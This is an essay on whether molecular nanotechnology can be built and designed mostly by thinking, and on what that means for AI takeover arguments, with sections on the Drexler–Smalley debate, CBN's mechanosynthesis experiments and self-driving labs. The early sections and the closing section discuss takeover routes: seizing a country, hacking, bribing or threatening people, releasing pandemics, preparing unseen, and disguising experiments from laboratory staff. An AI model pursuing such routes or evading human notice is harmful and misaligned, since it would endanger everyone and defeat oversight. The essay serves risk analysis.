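Anyone who drops nanotechnology from the argument has to say what an AI would do instead, and people have often skipped this step. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, says that people concerned about AI safety have written a lot about what advanced AI might be like and little about specific routes to catastrophe. It criticizes authors for often asserting a takeover without much detail and explaining it by citing a few capabilities, including self-replicating nanotechnology.

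*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how AI could kill everyone in a world where nanotechnology is impossible and no AI is vastly more intelligent than people. An AI first gains control of one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to a politician who wins an election. It then has robots build more robots for about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and finally attacks everyone else. Other countries might notice the factories, and rival AIs might use the delay to take over countries of their own. The plan could go wrong in many other places too, but none of it requires unproven physics.

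Steven Byrnes (2025), in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks an AI could move faster than that. Even if exotic nanotechnology doesn't exist, he thinks a superintelligence could earn or steal a great deal of money within days or weeks, break into nearly every computer, and hire, bribe, trick or threaten people into doing what it wanted. It might have them prevent anyone from building a rival and release new pandemics, and then rebuild industry for itself.

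A commenter objected that without people to maintain them, power grids would fail within days and the robots would stop working within weeks or months.

Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine that everybody on Earth had died, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI would run on a chip connected to a solar panel and control two robots. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips for decades, and the AI could find many more of both in empty houses and data centres. Each extra chip and panel would run another copy of it. When it eventually had to make new chips, it could draw the circuits with electron beams, which is far too slow for a competitive business but needs much simpler machines. The commenter had overlooked the solar panel, and agreed that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

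Yudkowsky has also resisted using a plague as the example instead of nanotechnology. When someone on LessWrong suggested that pandemics might put fewer people off, he answered that an AI without its own manufacturing would still need people. He also worried that people would imagine a film in which the heroes defeat the pandemic. But in the same discussion he said he expected that a superintelligence, unlike a moderately clever AI, could use existing robots to recover from an economic collapse. So even he seems to think an AI could manage without nanotechnology.

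Molecular nanotechnology looks replaceable as proof that AI could overpower people, but the alternatives have more steps, and most of them rely on people for longer.

### Taking over without warning

Nanotechnology is much harder to replace in Yudkowsky's best-known story, in which nobody notices anything until everybody dies. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, nanotechnology would let an AI prepare in secret, build what it needed within weeks, do without human workers, and kill everyone at once. It would also give the AI much better computers than its rivals had. An AI that built ordinary robot factories would have to hide them, or other countries could attack before the factories were finished.

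One LessWrong contributor used to think of nanotechnology mainly as an illustration, but came to see it as central to many takeover stories because foreseeable robots are nowhere near able to maintain a civilization. The contributor doubted that ruling out nanotechnology would delay a takeover much if an AI could still manipulate people at will, though blocking several of the easier routes together might.

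Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 30% chance of allowing a takeover without warning, and that all the other routes together have a 5% chance. If these are independent, the total is about a third, and it falls to 5% without nanotechnology. Someone can therefore believe that dropping the example hardly affects the chance that AI could take over, but greatly lowers the chance that it could do so without warning.

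A takeover with robots might still be quick by ordinary standards. Epoch AI cites work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in a matter of weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, it would grow about a thousandfold in twenty weeks. But Binder assumes that the robots already exist. Somebody would have to build them first, and that would be hard to do unnoticed.

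The commenter who argued with Byrnes thinks that even a delay of months would matter a great deal. If an AI can't do much outside its developer's data centres, the developer has a better chance of containing it by monitoring them. Governments might also notice trouble in time to change the rules. If a takeover lasted only days, they would have to rely on precautions they had already taken.

Byrnes was less reassured and asked why an AI couldn't do what Stalin did. Stalin wasn't superhumanly clever, and other people could in principle have jailed him for seizing power, but they didn't. The commenter replied that Stalin had been willing to wait a long time, already held an important post, and didn't have to build a civilization from almost nothing. Those differences explain why an AI might need longer, but Stalin's rise also shows that people can have years of warning and fail to act on it.

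### A task for a safe AI

Most of the alternatives that work well as threats are bad tasks to give an AI that we hope is safe. Few people would feel safer if a laboratory asked its AI to rig elections or break into every computer. Persuasion requires the AI to study people closely, which Yudkowsky hoped to avoid by choosing nanosystems. A conventional war would also require the AI to predict how its enemies would respond.

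One reader raised this problem with Yudkowsky. The reader had always thought nanotechnology was a fair stand-in for whatever an AI might invent. But as a practical plan for an AI with restricted abilities, it seemed to the reader to rest on many unstated assumptions about what nanotechnology could do. The reader suggested that the technologies that would stop the race might be impossible to design without thinking about minds.

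Yudkowsky answered by arguing from biology and physics that the technology is possible. He had good reason to defend that claim. The people who give the AI its task have to know what they are asking for, so here it isn't enough to say that an AI would find something else.

If nanotechnology is impossible, people who think a single decisive act is necessary need another task that is powerful enough and doesn't require the AI to study people closely. Good candidates are scarce. LessWrong's brain-scanning device doesn't qualify, because the AI builds it with nanotechnology. Alignment research doesn't need new physics, but Yudkowsky thinks it is more dangerous. People who agree with Christiano that no single decisive act is necessary don't need such a task, because they can give AIs many smaller ones.

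Treating nanotechnology as an illustration also weakens any conclusion drawn from it about the kind of mind an AI would need to take over, since other methods may require different thinking. Soares and Bensinger's argument about plans partly avoids this problem because it concerns ambitious plans in general. Someone who stopped relying on nanotechnology could keep that argument, but could no longer use the difficulty of arranging atoms as evidence for it.

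## Can molecular nanotechnology be built?

People who argue about whether molecular nanotechnology is possible may have any of four claims in mind:

- The laws of physics permit it.
- Somebody could actually build it, given enough time.
- Somebody could build it soon.
- The machines could multiply in the open, living on sunlight and air.

Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support the others. Physics permits a city on Mars, for example, but that doesn't mean people will live in one soon. The kind of nanotechnology required also depends on what the example is for. The scenario in *AGI Ruin*, in which everybody dies at about the same time, requires machines that multiply in the open, but a nanofactory confined to a lab bench is enough for asking how intelligent a designer would have to be.

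### What *Nanosystems* calculates

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler tries to work out what a molecular factory could do, though nobody yet knows how to make one. He sticks to known physics and prefers designs that are easy to analyse, even where better ones might exist. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters in which Drexler summarized the book. The factory he describes has devices that position molecules, computers for control and conveyors to carry parts. Like other complex machinery, it has spares in case of breakdowns.

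The argument that molecular nanotechnology would be fast rests mostly on geometry. A part a million times smaller has a millionth as far to travel, so at the same speed it can make a million times as many strokes per second. Each kilogram of machinery can then handle a million times as much material per second.

The case for its accuracy depends on stiffness, because everything vibrates at room temperature. If the arm holding a molecule behaves like a spring of stiffness k, its tip typically strays by √(k_BT/k), where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, and the chance of finding the tip that far off position in a given direction is less than one in ten trillion. With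 an arm a tenth as stiff, the chance is about one in sixty. This is a large part of why Drexler wants to build with diamond and similar solids rather than floppier materials such as proteins.

*Nanosystems* does not contain a complete design for a nanofactory or a method for building the first one. In 2003 Drexler suggested starting with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid, using them to gain a little control over the position of other molecules, and then building better systems with that control. His reliability estimates apply to "suitably chosen reactants", which still have to be found.

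### Smalley's fingers

Drexler's correspondent in 2003 was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped molecules of carbon. In 2001 he had argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. Fingers made of atoms, he said, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

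Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. When two molecules react, their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. Enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers. But Smalley's misreading was understandable. As the Foresight Institute recalls, *Engines of Creation* had described assemblers that could "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", which sounds like picking up atoms and putting them down.

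Smalley then argued that an assembler using something like enzymes would have to work in water, where it could not make steel or a crystal of silicon. He was granting only that assemblers working in water could do precise chemistry, but the Foresight Institute took this as an admission about assemblers in general. Drexler answered that his factories contain no enzymes and achieve precision by controlling the position of molecules.

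In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together will usually produce a reaction, but not the one you want. He expected the list of reactions that work reliably to be "very, very short". He argued that doing better would require an enzyme-like tool, which would have to work in a liquid. He also accused Drexler of having frightened children, but whether that is true has no bearing on the chemistry.

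Smalley was too sure that enzymes need water. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) notes that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't work in a watery environment. But he asked a good question about the length of the list, and neither man could answer it by letter.

### Soft machines

Richard Jones, the physicist who doubts that politics held nanotechnology back, makes a more careful case in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). At the scale of a protein, water is as thick as treacle, molecules batter everything from all sides, and surfaces stick together. Cells use these conditions. The collisions bring parts together, the stickiness holds matching parts in place, and a floppy protein can do work by changing shape. Drexler's machines would have to resist the same forces by being stiff and operating in a vacuum.

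Jones thinks the practical obstacles to building such machines are far worse than their supporters suppose, though he doesn't claim the machines are physically impossible. He thinks engineers would get further by copying biology. He has also engaged with the people he criticizes, and the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007) lists him as a participant.

One of his worries is that the parts may not keep their shape. A gear of a few thousand atoms is nearly all surface, and surface atoms have spare bonds, so they often shift to bond with each other. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* reports this happening in silicon, even at four degrees above absolute zero. When researchers removed two atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind moved to form a new pair.

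Drexler's side can reply that designers can cap the spare bonds, often with hydrogen, and choose structures that don't rearrange. The stiffness calculation is also a good answer to worries about heat. But these answers concern a finished factory. The route Drexler proposed begins with soft machines in liquid, where everything Jones describes applies. There may be no easy way to get from those to dry machines made of diamond.

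At the end of the letters Drexler asked for an independent review, and the National Research Council provided something close to one. Its committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning silicon at the scale of atoms. It calculated that factories would reach that scale in about 40 years if the smallest features on chips kept halving every five years, though it didn't offer this as a forecast. It was more guarded about making computers or buildings cheaply from the atom up. The machinery would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. According to the Foresight Institute's *national academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee saw no experiments that could support a prediction of how reliable such systems would be, and it called for some to be done.

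Drexler didn't dispute this. In *molecular manufacturing* (2010), a blog post, he advised anyone who hadn't studied the subject closely to treat the committee's conclusions as a rough approximation of the truth. Drexler, Jones and the committee therefore disagree less than the letters suggest. None of them thinks the laws of physics rule out a nanofactory, and all leave open whether anyone can make one that works.

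### Ten months on diamond

In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler, started the Nanofactory Collaboration to try to build molecular nanotechnology. They planned to make diamond by mechanosynthesis, then assemble complicated structures under a program's control, then run many devices in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

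Nearly all their published work was theory. In a 2004 paper, Mann, Freitas, Merkle and a colleague simulated a tool for placing two carbon atoms on diamond. The tool was a small diamond-like cage that held the carbon with two germanium atoms. The carbon bonded easily to the diamond because this released about 3 electronvolts (a strong chemical bond takes roughly 4 or 5 to break). But withdrawing the tool would tend to pull the carbon back off, because breaking the carbon's bonds to the diamond took less energy than breaking its bonds to the tool.

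In the simulated trials, the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a version with silicon failed every time. A later paper on the same tools argued that this simulation was too simple, and that the germanium tool worked every time in a better one. Because the two simulations disagreed so widely, the tool needed to be tested in a physical experiment.

The collaboration had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He had argued in 2004 that even the simplest of these reactions was close to impossible in practice, but he thought the work was worth doing. His team started working on diamond in 2008, using an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine probe. After ten months they had a few poor images and had not placed any carbon.

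The team switched from diamond to silicon for mundane reasons. The probe's tip often gets damaged, and on silicon a researcher can restore it by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the probe to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond is also difficult to prepare, while silicon needs little more than heating with a strong current. On silicon, the team made a tiny mechanical switch that worked when they pushed it with the probe. The collaboration petered out in the early 2010s without placing a single carbon atom on diamond.

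This is weak evidence about what physics allows, since only one team tried, for less than a year. It is better evidence about timetables, because the theorists had spent years comparing tools for a surface that nobody in the project could see clearly.

### Eighteen carbon atoms

Freitas and Merkle turn up again among the co-authors of the recent experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, which the Canadian government and a banknote printer help to pay for. The tool in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, from May 2026, is a relative of the one they simulated. It too is a diamond-like cage in which germanium holds a pair of carbon atoms, but it stands on three legs on a piece of silicon and works on silicon instead of diamond. Placing a pair goes like this:

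1. The researchers cover a second piece of silicon with hydrogen so that it won't react, then use a voltage to knock off two hydrogen atoms where they want the carbon.
2. They strip a protective iodine atom from the tool, which exposes the carbon.
3. With the voltage off, they push the two sides together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each try, until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
4. They pull back. The bond to the germanium breaks, and the carbon settles across the gap between two rows of silicon atoms.
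5. They move to a fresh tool to see what happened, because each tool carries only one pair.

They placed single pairs correctly in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They made an X from nine pairs (eighteen atoms). They also added a second pair to one already in place, forming a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. They then made another chain beside it. The patterns lasted for days or weeks in the cold.

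That is everything they built, and none of it contains diamond, has moving parts, or is more than a few atoms high. The tools were made by ordinary chemistry and landed on the silicon at random.

Even so, the experiments bear directly on Smalley's objections. They formed strong bonds at chosen places without an enzyme or liquid. The tool also released the carbon, although calculations had suggested that it would hold the carbon very slightly more tightly than the silicon did.

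Smalley was partly right about unwanted reactions. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* reports that on silicon without hydrogen, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. But Drexler had said that if a reaction goes wrong, one should change the conditions or the reactants, and both changes worked. With hydrogen on the surface, the tool succeeded 93% of the time. To remove silicon, the researchers swapped the germanium for carbon and shortened the legs, and the new tool removed an atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the much milder temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero. They also removed a stray atom that one of these operations had left on the surface, which is a start on correcting errors.

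*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* reports removing hydrogen successfully in 27 of 28 trials. This brings the number of reactions CBN can do reliably to about four: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding carbon to silicon, and adding carbon to carbon. The list is still very short, but Smalley gave no reason why more reactions couldn't be added.

Damian Allis, a co-author who had worked on the theory for 22 years, suggested that the controversy may be over, according to Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026). That is fair if he means the controversy over mechanosynthesis, since people can make strong bonds by holding molecules in place. Whether they can make a factory that way is a separate and mostly quantitative question.

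### One placement a minute

A project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory shows roughly how fast this kind of work goes when a machine does most of it. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) used AI to push carbon monoxide molecules across cold copper. One model found the molecules in the microscope's images. Another chose the voltage, current and speed for each push, after learning from earlier pushes which settings brought molecules closer to their targets. They built a honeycomb pattern of 37 molecules in which electrons behaved as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

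AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that the work took about 900 moves over 25 hours, at roughly a minute per move. That is about 24 moves per molecule in the pattern, and a person still had to step in when the microscope's tip went bad. The chemistry was also much easier than CBN's, because the molecules only slid across the copper and didn't have to bond to each other.

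If a machine could place one atom a minute without error, which is a generous assumption, it would take 43 hours to build the smaller of the two manipulator arms designed on paper, which has 2,596 atoms. A gram of carbon has about 5 × 10²² atoms and would take nearly 10¹⁷ years, about seven million times the age of the universe.

| Speed of each device | Time for one device to make a gram | Devices needed to make a gram a day |
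|---|---|---|
| One atom a minute | 10¹⁷ years | 35 billion billion |
| One atom a second | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years | 580 million billion |
| A million atoms a second (Drexler's 2003 estimate) | 1.6 billion years | 580 billion |

Better microscopes won't close this gap. Even if each device placed 100 million atoms a second, a rate Drexler has also suggested, making a gram a day would take nearly six billion devices. Production at that scale therefore depends on machines that can make each other.

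Copying would greatly increase output. If the 2,596-atom arm could build another arm at one atom a minute, and every arm kept building more, there would be a gram of arms after 64 doublings, which would take less than four months. No real arm could do this alone. It would need a supply of prepared molecules, something to control it and somewhere clean to work, and the machinery for all that would probably be much bigger than the arm and would need copying too.

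Errors also accumulate. If each placement works 93% of the time and nobody corrects the failures, the chance of getting all 2,596 right is 0.93²⁵⁹⁶, or about 10⁻⁸². Building even half the arms without a mistake would require an error rate below one in 3,700. Drexler expects reactions to be far more reliable than that, comparable to the switches in a computer. CBN's best results so far are 100 successes out of 100 and 63 out of 63. These are encouraging, but they include far too few trials to show an error rate of one in 3,700, let alone one in a trillion.

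It remains uncertain whether anybody can build a nanofactory at all, though it looks more likely than it did in 2023, when nobody had placed carbon in this way. Human researchers are very unlikely to build one soon. The Nanofactory Collaboration's plan has four stages, and it scheduled the first three to be finished by 2023. The field has just about completed the first, on an easier material. AI might speed this up a great deal, depending on how far thinking can replace the remaining trial and error.

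### Out in the open

All the CBN experiments took place in an extremely good vacuum, because an exposed pair of carbon atoms will react with almost anything it touches. A nanofactory could keep its interior just as clean and take in purified ingredients, but a free-living replicator would have to use air and water as raw materials without letting either spoil its tools.

Critics who approach the question from chemistry think a hard, dry, self-replicating machine the size of a bacterium is hopeless. With no liquid inside, its parts would cling together. If it kept a vacuum inside, some gas would leak in whenever it took in material, and pumping the gas out would take more energy than its living competitors use. The chemicals that can build diamond are so reactive that they would destroy any enzyme-like device used to make them. A machine with a diamond shell also has no obvious way to take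 the shell apart at ordinary temperatures when it needs to grow or divide. A designer could solve these problems by adding water, enzymes and a ribosome to make the enzymes, but the machine would then be a living cell and would not need its robot arms.

Defenders answer that a machine could control reactions by positioning molecules precisely enough, without the enzymes that cells use. They also complain that the critics assert a lot and seldom engage with the calculations in *Nanosystems*. Both points are reasonable, and it isn't clear that a replicator would have to open its own shell, since it might build its offspring in a separate chamber. But the calculations are for factories, which Drexler now prefers to tiny replicators. Until somebody produces a detailed design for a diamond replicator that takes in raw materials, builds and keeps itself clean, there is little reason to be confident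 that one could survive outdoors.

Algae already multiply outdoors, so an AI that wanted to make something else that can might do better to start from an alga than from a diamond gear. It would then be doing genetic engineering, with a working example to take apart and modify.

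## Could it be designed mostly by thinking?

Whether an AI starts from an alga or a diamond gear, it has to find out which designs work. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could do this mainly by thinking and wouldn't need very long for testing. Others reply that the facts a designer needs aren't in any book or database yet, so somebody will have to measure them. If thinking is enough, an AI could produce a finished design almost without warning, but otherwise it might spend years waiting for lab results.

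### Waiting for results

Suppose a project would take human researchers ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster, a speedup Yudkowsky and Soares consider a low estimate for a superintelligence, would finish the thinking in about eight hours, but the project would still take a year. In general, if thinking takes time T, experiments take time E, and the AI thinks s times faster, the total is T/s + E, which can't fall below E however fast the AI thinks.

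Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, but they argue that better thinking also reduces E. An AI might:

- find the answer in old data, and skip the experiment
- run many quick, unreliable tests at once in place of a slow, reliable one
- order a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs one by one
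- build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is correct.

Their main historical example is Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers took years to test the theory by photographing stars during an eclipse, but careful physicists didn't have to wait for the eclipse, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's couldn't. The example shows that old data can settle a new question. But astronomers had tracked Mercury for centuries for other reasons, whereas nobody had a reason to measure how a germanium tool puts carbon on silicon until someone wanted to build that way.

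They also point out that engineers think much harder before launching a space probe than before changing software, because a failed probe costs so much more. But most of a probe's parts have been through years of testing on the ground. The Human Genome Project, another of their examples, finished only two years (13%) ahead of its fifteen-year plan. It is a better example than that small saving makes it seem, because researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, once their methods had improved.

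### The cost of an exact answer

An AI could avoid many experiments if it could calculate what atoms will do. Physicists have known the basic equation since 1926, but it is extremely hard to solve for more than a few electrons. Electrons repel each other, so the likely position of each depends on the positions of all the others, and an exact solution has to cover every possible arrangement.

In a simplified version, each electron sits in an orbital, a kind of slot with room for two electrons of opposite spin. With M orbitals and N electrons, half with each spin, the number of arrangements is the square of the number of ways to choose N/2 orbitals from M. The table gives the memory a computer would need to store one eight-byte number for each arrangement.

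| Electrons (with as many orbitals) | Arrangements | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63,504 | Half a megabyte |
| 20 | 34 billion | 270 gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.9 × 10²² | 150 billion terabytes |

A phone could store the first of these and a large server the second, but no computer could store the third. Benzene has only twelve atoms but 42 electrons, and the 2,596-atom manipulator arm would have many thousands. Intelligence can't shrink the table, but it might help an AI find a method that doesn't need the whole table. Chemists already have several such methods.

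### What the approximations give up

The most common method, density functional theory, works with the density of electrons at each point in space instead of every arrangement of them. In its usual forms, the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. Going from 20 electrons to 40 therefore makes the calculation take about eight times as long, whereas it makes the exact table more than 500 billion times larger.

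In principle, the electron density is enough to determine the exact energy. But nobody knows one part of the formula, which covers the subtler ways electrons avoid each other, so chemists have to approximate it. With common approximations, the calculated reaction barrier (the energy molecules need to react) is often off by a few tenths of an electronvolt. These approximations also miss much of the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules unless chemists add a correction.

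A few tenths of an electronvolt is less than a tenth of the energy of a strong bond, but it can determine whether a reaction is useful. A reaction's rate is proportional to e^(−E/k_BT), where E is the energy barrier and k_BT is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. An error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier therefore changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 50, and an error of 0.3 changes it by a factor of more than 100,000.

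A builder cares most about the gap between the barrier for the right reaction and the barrier for the likeliest wrong one. For half of those 2,596-atom arms to come out perfect, no more than one placement in 3,700 can go wrong. At room temperature, that requires a gap of about 0.21 electronvolts. If a calculation finds that gap but overestimates it by 0.2 electronvolts, about two placements in five will go wrong.

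Drexler's answer is to leave a margin for error. In his book *Radical Abundance*, which a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, he notes that nobody calculates the strength of a steel from the laws of physics. Engineers look it up, or pull on a sample until it breaks, and then make a bridge stronger than it needs to be. A designer of molecular machines could likewise use only reactions with a very wide energy gap. A gap of about 0.7 electronvolts would keep errors to one in a trillion, so a calculated gap of 1 electronvolt would be safe even if the calculation was 0.3 electronvolts too high.

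This is a good answer, and it means inaccurate simulations don't rule out designing by thought. But requiring a wide gap shortens the list of usable reactions, which Smalley already expected to be very short. And the bridge engineers don't work by thought alone, since they begin with a measurement.

Machine-learned force fields are much faster than density functional theory. Researchers train a neural network on a large number of quantum calculations so that it can predict the forces on atoms in new arrangements. The network usually reproduces the errors in those calculations. It may also be badly wrong about arrangements unlike its training examples, and a new kind of machine is likely to contain such arrangements. As a remedy, *The convergent laboratory* (2026) proposes using quantum computers to calculate the cases where the electrons' behaviour is too intertwined for the usual approximations,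 then training the force field on the results. This is still a plan for the near future.

AI is also getting better at running simulations. *Autonomous heterogeneous catalyst discovery with a self-evolving multi-agent digital twin* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that simulate reactions on catalyst surfaces. By learning from earlier runs, the agents raised their success rate at one difficult stage from 41% to 84% across 600 surfaces. That stage is part of finding the transition state, the brief high-energy arrangement that atoms pass through as they react. But a simulation can run successfully and still be wrong about a real surface, and it covers only what somebody thought to include. Moriarty's team spent much of its ten months on diamond struggling with damaged probe tips, which a simulation of the reaction would not have predicted.

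### The lesson of AlphaFold

Protein folding is the best natural experiment on how far thinking can replace trials, because Yudkowsky named it in advance as the first step of his 2008 scenario. Skeptics had reason to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve it. A protein is a long, floppy chain that many weak forces pull in different directions, and a small error early in the folding might spoil everything after it.

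AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction, though not protein design, without simulating the folding. Replying to *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, Yudkowsky said that the post's style of argument would have ruled out AlphaFold 2 as well. He added that he had considered this step the hardest in his route, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for special proteins chosen because they fold predictably.

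He is right that a calculation can look hopeless from first principles and still have a shortcut. Anyone who concludes from the table of electron arrangements that no AI could design a molecular machine is repeating the mistake of those who doubted him in 2008.

But AlphaFold 2 relied on experimental data. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades, mostly by shining X-rays through crystals. A single structure could take a researcher years. AlphaFold 2 also compares related proteins from many species, so it benefits from a very long series of trials by natural selection. This reliance on data supports the people who say that nanotechnology lacks the data it needs. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable archive. CBN's published experiments cover about four reactions and several hundred attempts.

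AlphaFold 2 also casts doubt on Yudkowsky's view of what kind of mind the work takes. He had assigned this step to a superintelligence, but a specialized program that does no planning did most of it.

One commenter objected that AlphaFold 2 had not solved the problem, since its predictions are low-confidence for some parts of proteins, such as long loops, and it can't predict how proteins fold when they interact. The first point is fair, but the second was too pessimistic even in 2023, because DeepMind had released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for groups of proteins, in 2021. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, though not perfectly. Researchers now use AI to design new proteins, but they usually make a batch of candidates and test them to find which work. An AI building with proteins would therefore start with far more data and far better tools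 than one building with diamond.

### Getting it right the first time

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* sets out the case for experiment most directly. It doesn't dispute that nanobots are possible. The argument is roughly as follows:

1. To design a new kind of machine, even a superintelligence needs data on how the parts behave.
2. For nanomachines that aren't based on existing life, much of this data doesn't exist.
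3. Only experiments on those particular parts can supply it.
4. For now, such experiments need excellent laboratories, and people run them.
5. So people could delay nanobots for years if they wanted to, and could study very capable AIs in the meantime.

Engineers often design complicated circuit boards that work the first time. The post answers this objection by noting that they use chips whose behaviour other people have already measured thoroughly. A commenter used the same point to argue that once an AI understands a few building blocks very well, it can design large machines from them without simulating every atom, so it might need experiments only for the blocks. That would save a lot of work, but those experiments would still have to come first. The commenter also suggested that an AI could check its simulations against published measurements, such as the heating curve of water, which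 depends on how huge numbers of molecules interact.

Another commenter argued that people depend on experiments partly because they make so many mistakes in long chains of reasoning. A mind that rarely made such mistakes could combine many weak clues from existing data and test its ideas by how well they predicted that data. It could also send out several designs in parallel, or a design that experiments and adjusts itself without reporting back. The post's author replied that even 10,000 parallel attempts wouldn't be enough, because the AI would be choosing them without the data it needed. The commenter would rather not bet at even odds on whether a superintelligence could do it with no experiments beforehand, but would bet yes if forced to.

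An AI might also disguise its experiments as something harmless. According to the post, though, experiments on other things wouldn't teach it much about nanomachines. This is a good answer for diamond, since very few laboratories can do mechanosynthesis and their staff would recognize such an experiment. It is a weaker answer for proteins, because laboratories all over the world make them to order, and a technician who makes one may not know what it's for.

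The author expected the argument to get weaker as factories and laboratories became more automated, and suggested that using AI in biotechnology laboratories might be a bad idea for now. Three years later, AI systems are choosing experiments in chemistry laboratories, and robots are carrying them out.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm picks an experiment, automated equipment performs it, and the algorithm uses the result to pick the next one. These laboratories provide direct evidence on how much AI reduces the number of trials.

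*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that measured how much an algorithm for choosing experiments reduced the number needed to reach a given result. The median reduction was a factor of six, with a range from 1.3 to 100. Most of the studies compared the algorithm with choosing experiments at random, which no competent chemist does.

The few comparisons with people are less dramatic. In one, 50 expert chemists and an algorithm each tried to get the highest yield from a reaction. The chemists did better over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the algorithm overtook them on average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. In another study, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and an algorithm needed 10.

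These algorithms also adjusted a handful of quantities, such as temperature and the proportions of ingredients, to meet a goal people had set. *Data-driven optimization* (2026) warns that the standard method works poorly with dozens of quantities to adjust and money for only a few experiments. Adesiji and colleagues also found in simulations that algorithms need more experiments to find sharper peaks. If working molecular machines are rare and most near misses do nothing, the peaks are very sharp.

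Automation also makes each experiment quicker. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a system that used tiny moving droplets as test tubes. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, to make a lead-free nanomaterial brighter. Mechanosynthesis would be harder to speed up this way, since even the AI-guided microscope at Oak Ridge, which only slid molecules across copper, took about a minute per move.

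Newer systems also choose what to investigate. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 worked with a robotic laboratory to find an additive that improved a reaction used in making drugs. The additive raised yields for more than 80% of the starting materials tested. Molecule.one, the company that owns the laboratory, ran a more ambitious project with Google that October.

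UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's AI, Maria, took three days to propose a new reaction and a detailed plan. The reaction would remove a nitrogen atom and join two common molecular pieces through carbon. Robots then ran 384 experiments, and nearly all of them failed because two of the ingredients were incompatible, which neither the AI nor the chemists had predicted. One experiment worked because it happened to leave out one of those two ingredients. The next round succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts, and the last in six of seven. The project took a month.

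That first round is a good test of the idea that an AI can make up for missing data by running many experiments at once. The large batch helped because the AI had varied its guesses enough for one to avoid a mistaken assumption. If all the experiments had rested on that assumption, the AI might have learned little more from hundreds of them than from a few.

According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, Maria planned the 384 experiments in half an hour, but the analysed results weren't ready until about eight days later. Each round needed the results of the one before, so the total time depended more on the number of rounds than on the number of experiments. If molecular nanotechnology took a hundred rounds of eight days each, just waiting for the results would take more than two years.

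A superintelligence might well need far fewer rounds than Gemini, so this evidence doesn't disprove Yudkowsky and Soares's guess. But it is the best evidence available, and it shows AI reducing the number of trials several-fold without coming close to eliminating them. A short testing phase seems unlikely for diamond machinery, because there is so little data on it, but more plausible for machines made of protein.

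### What many trials would ask of an AI

If nanotechnology takes many rounds of experiments, an AI loses much of the advantage of thinking fast, and people get repeated chances to notice what it is doing. The work would probably still be quicker than developing a drug, because nobody would have to run clinical trials. Oversight would also depend on whether people did the laboratory work, because a robot that mixes whatever an AI asks for would not flag a suspicious request.

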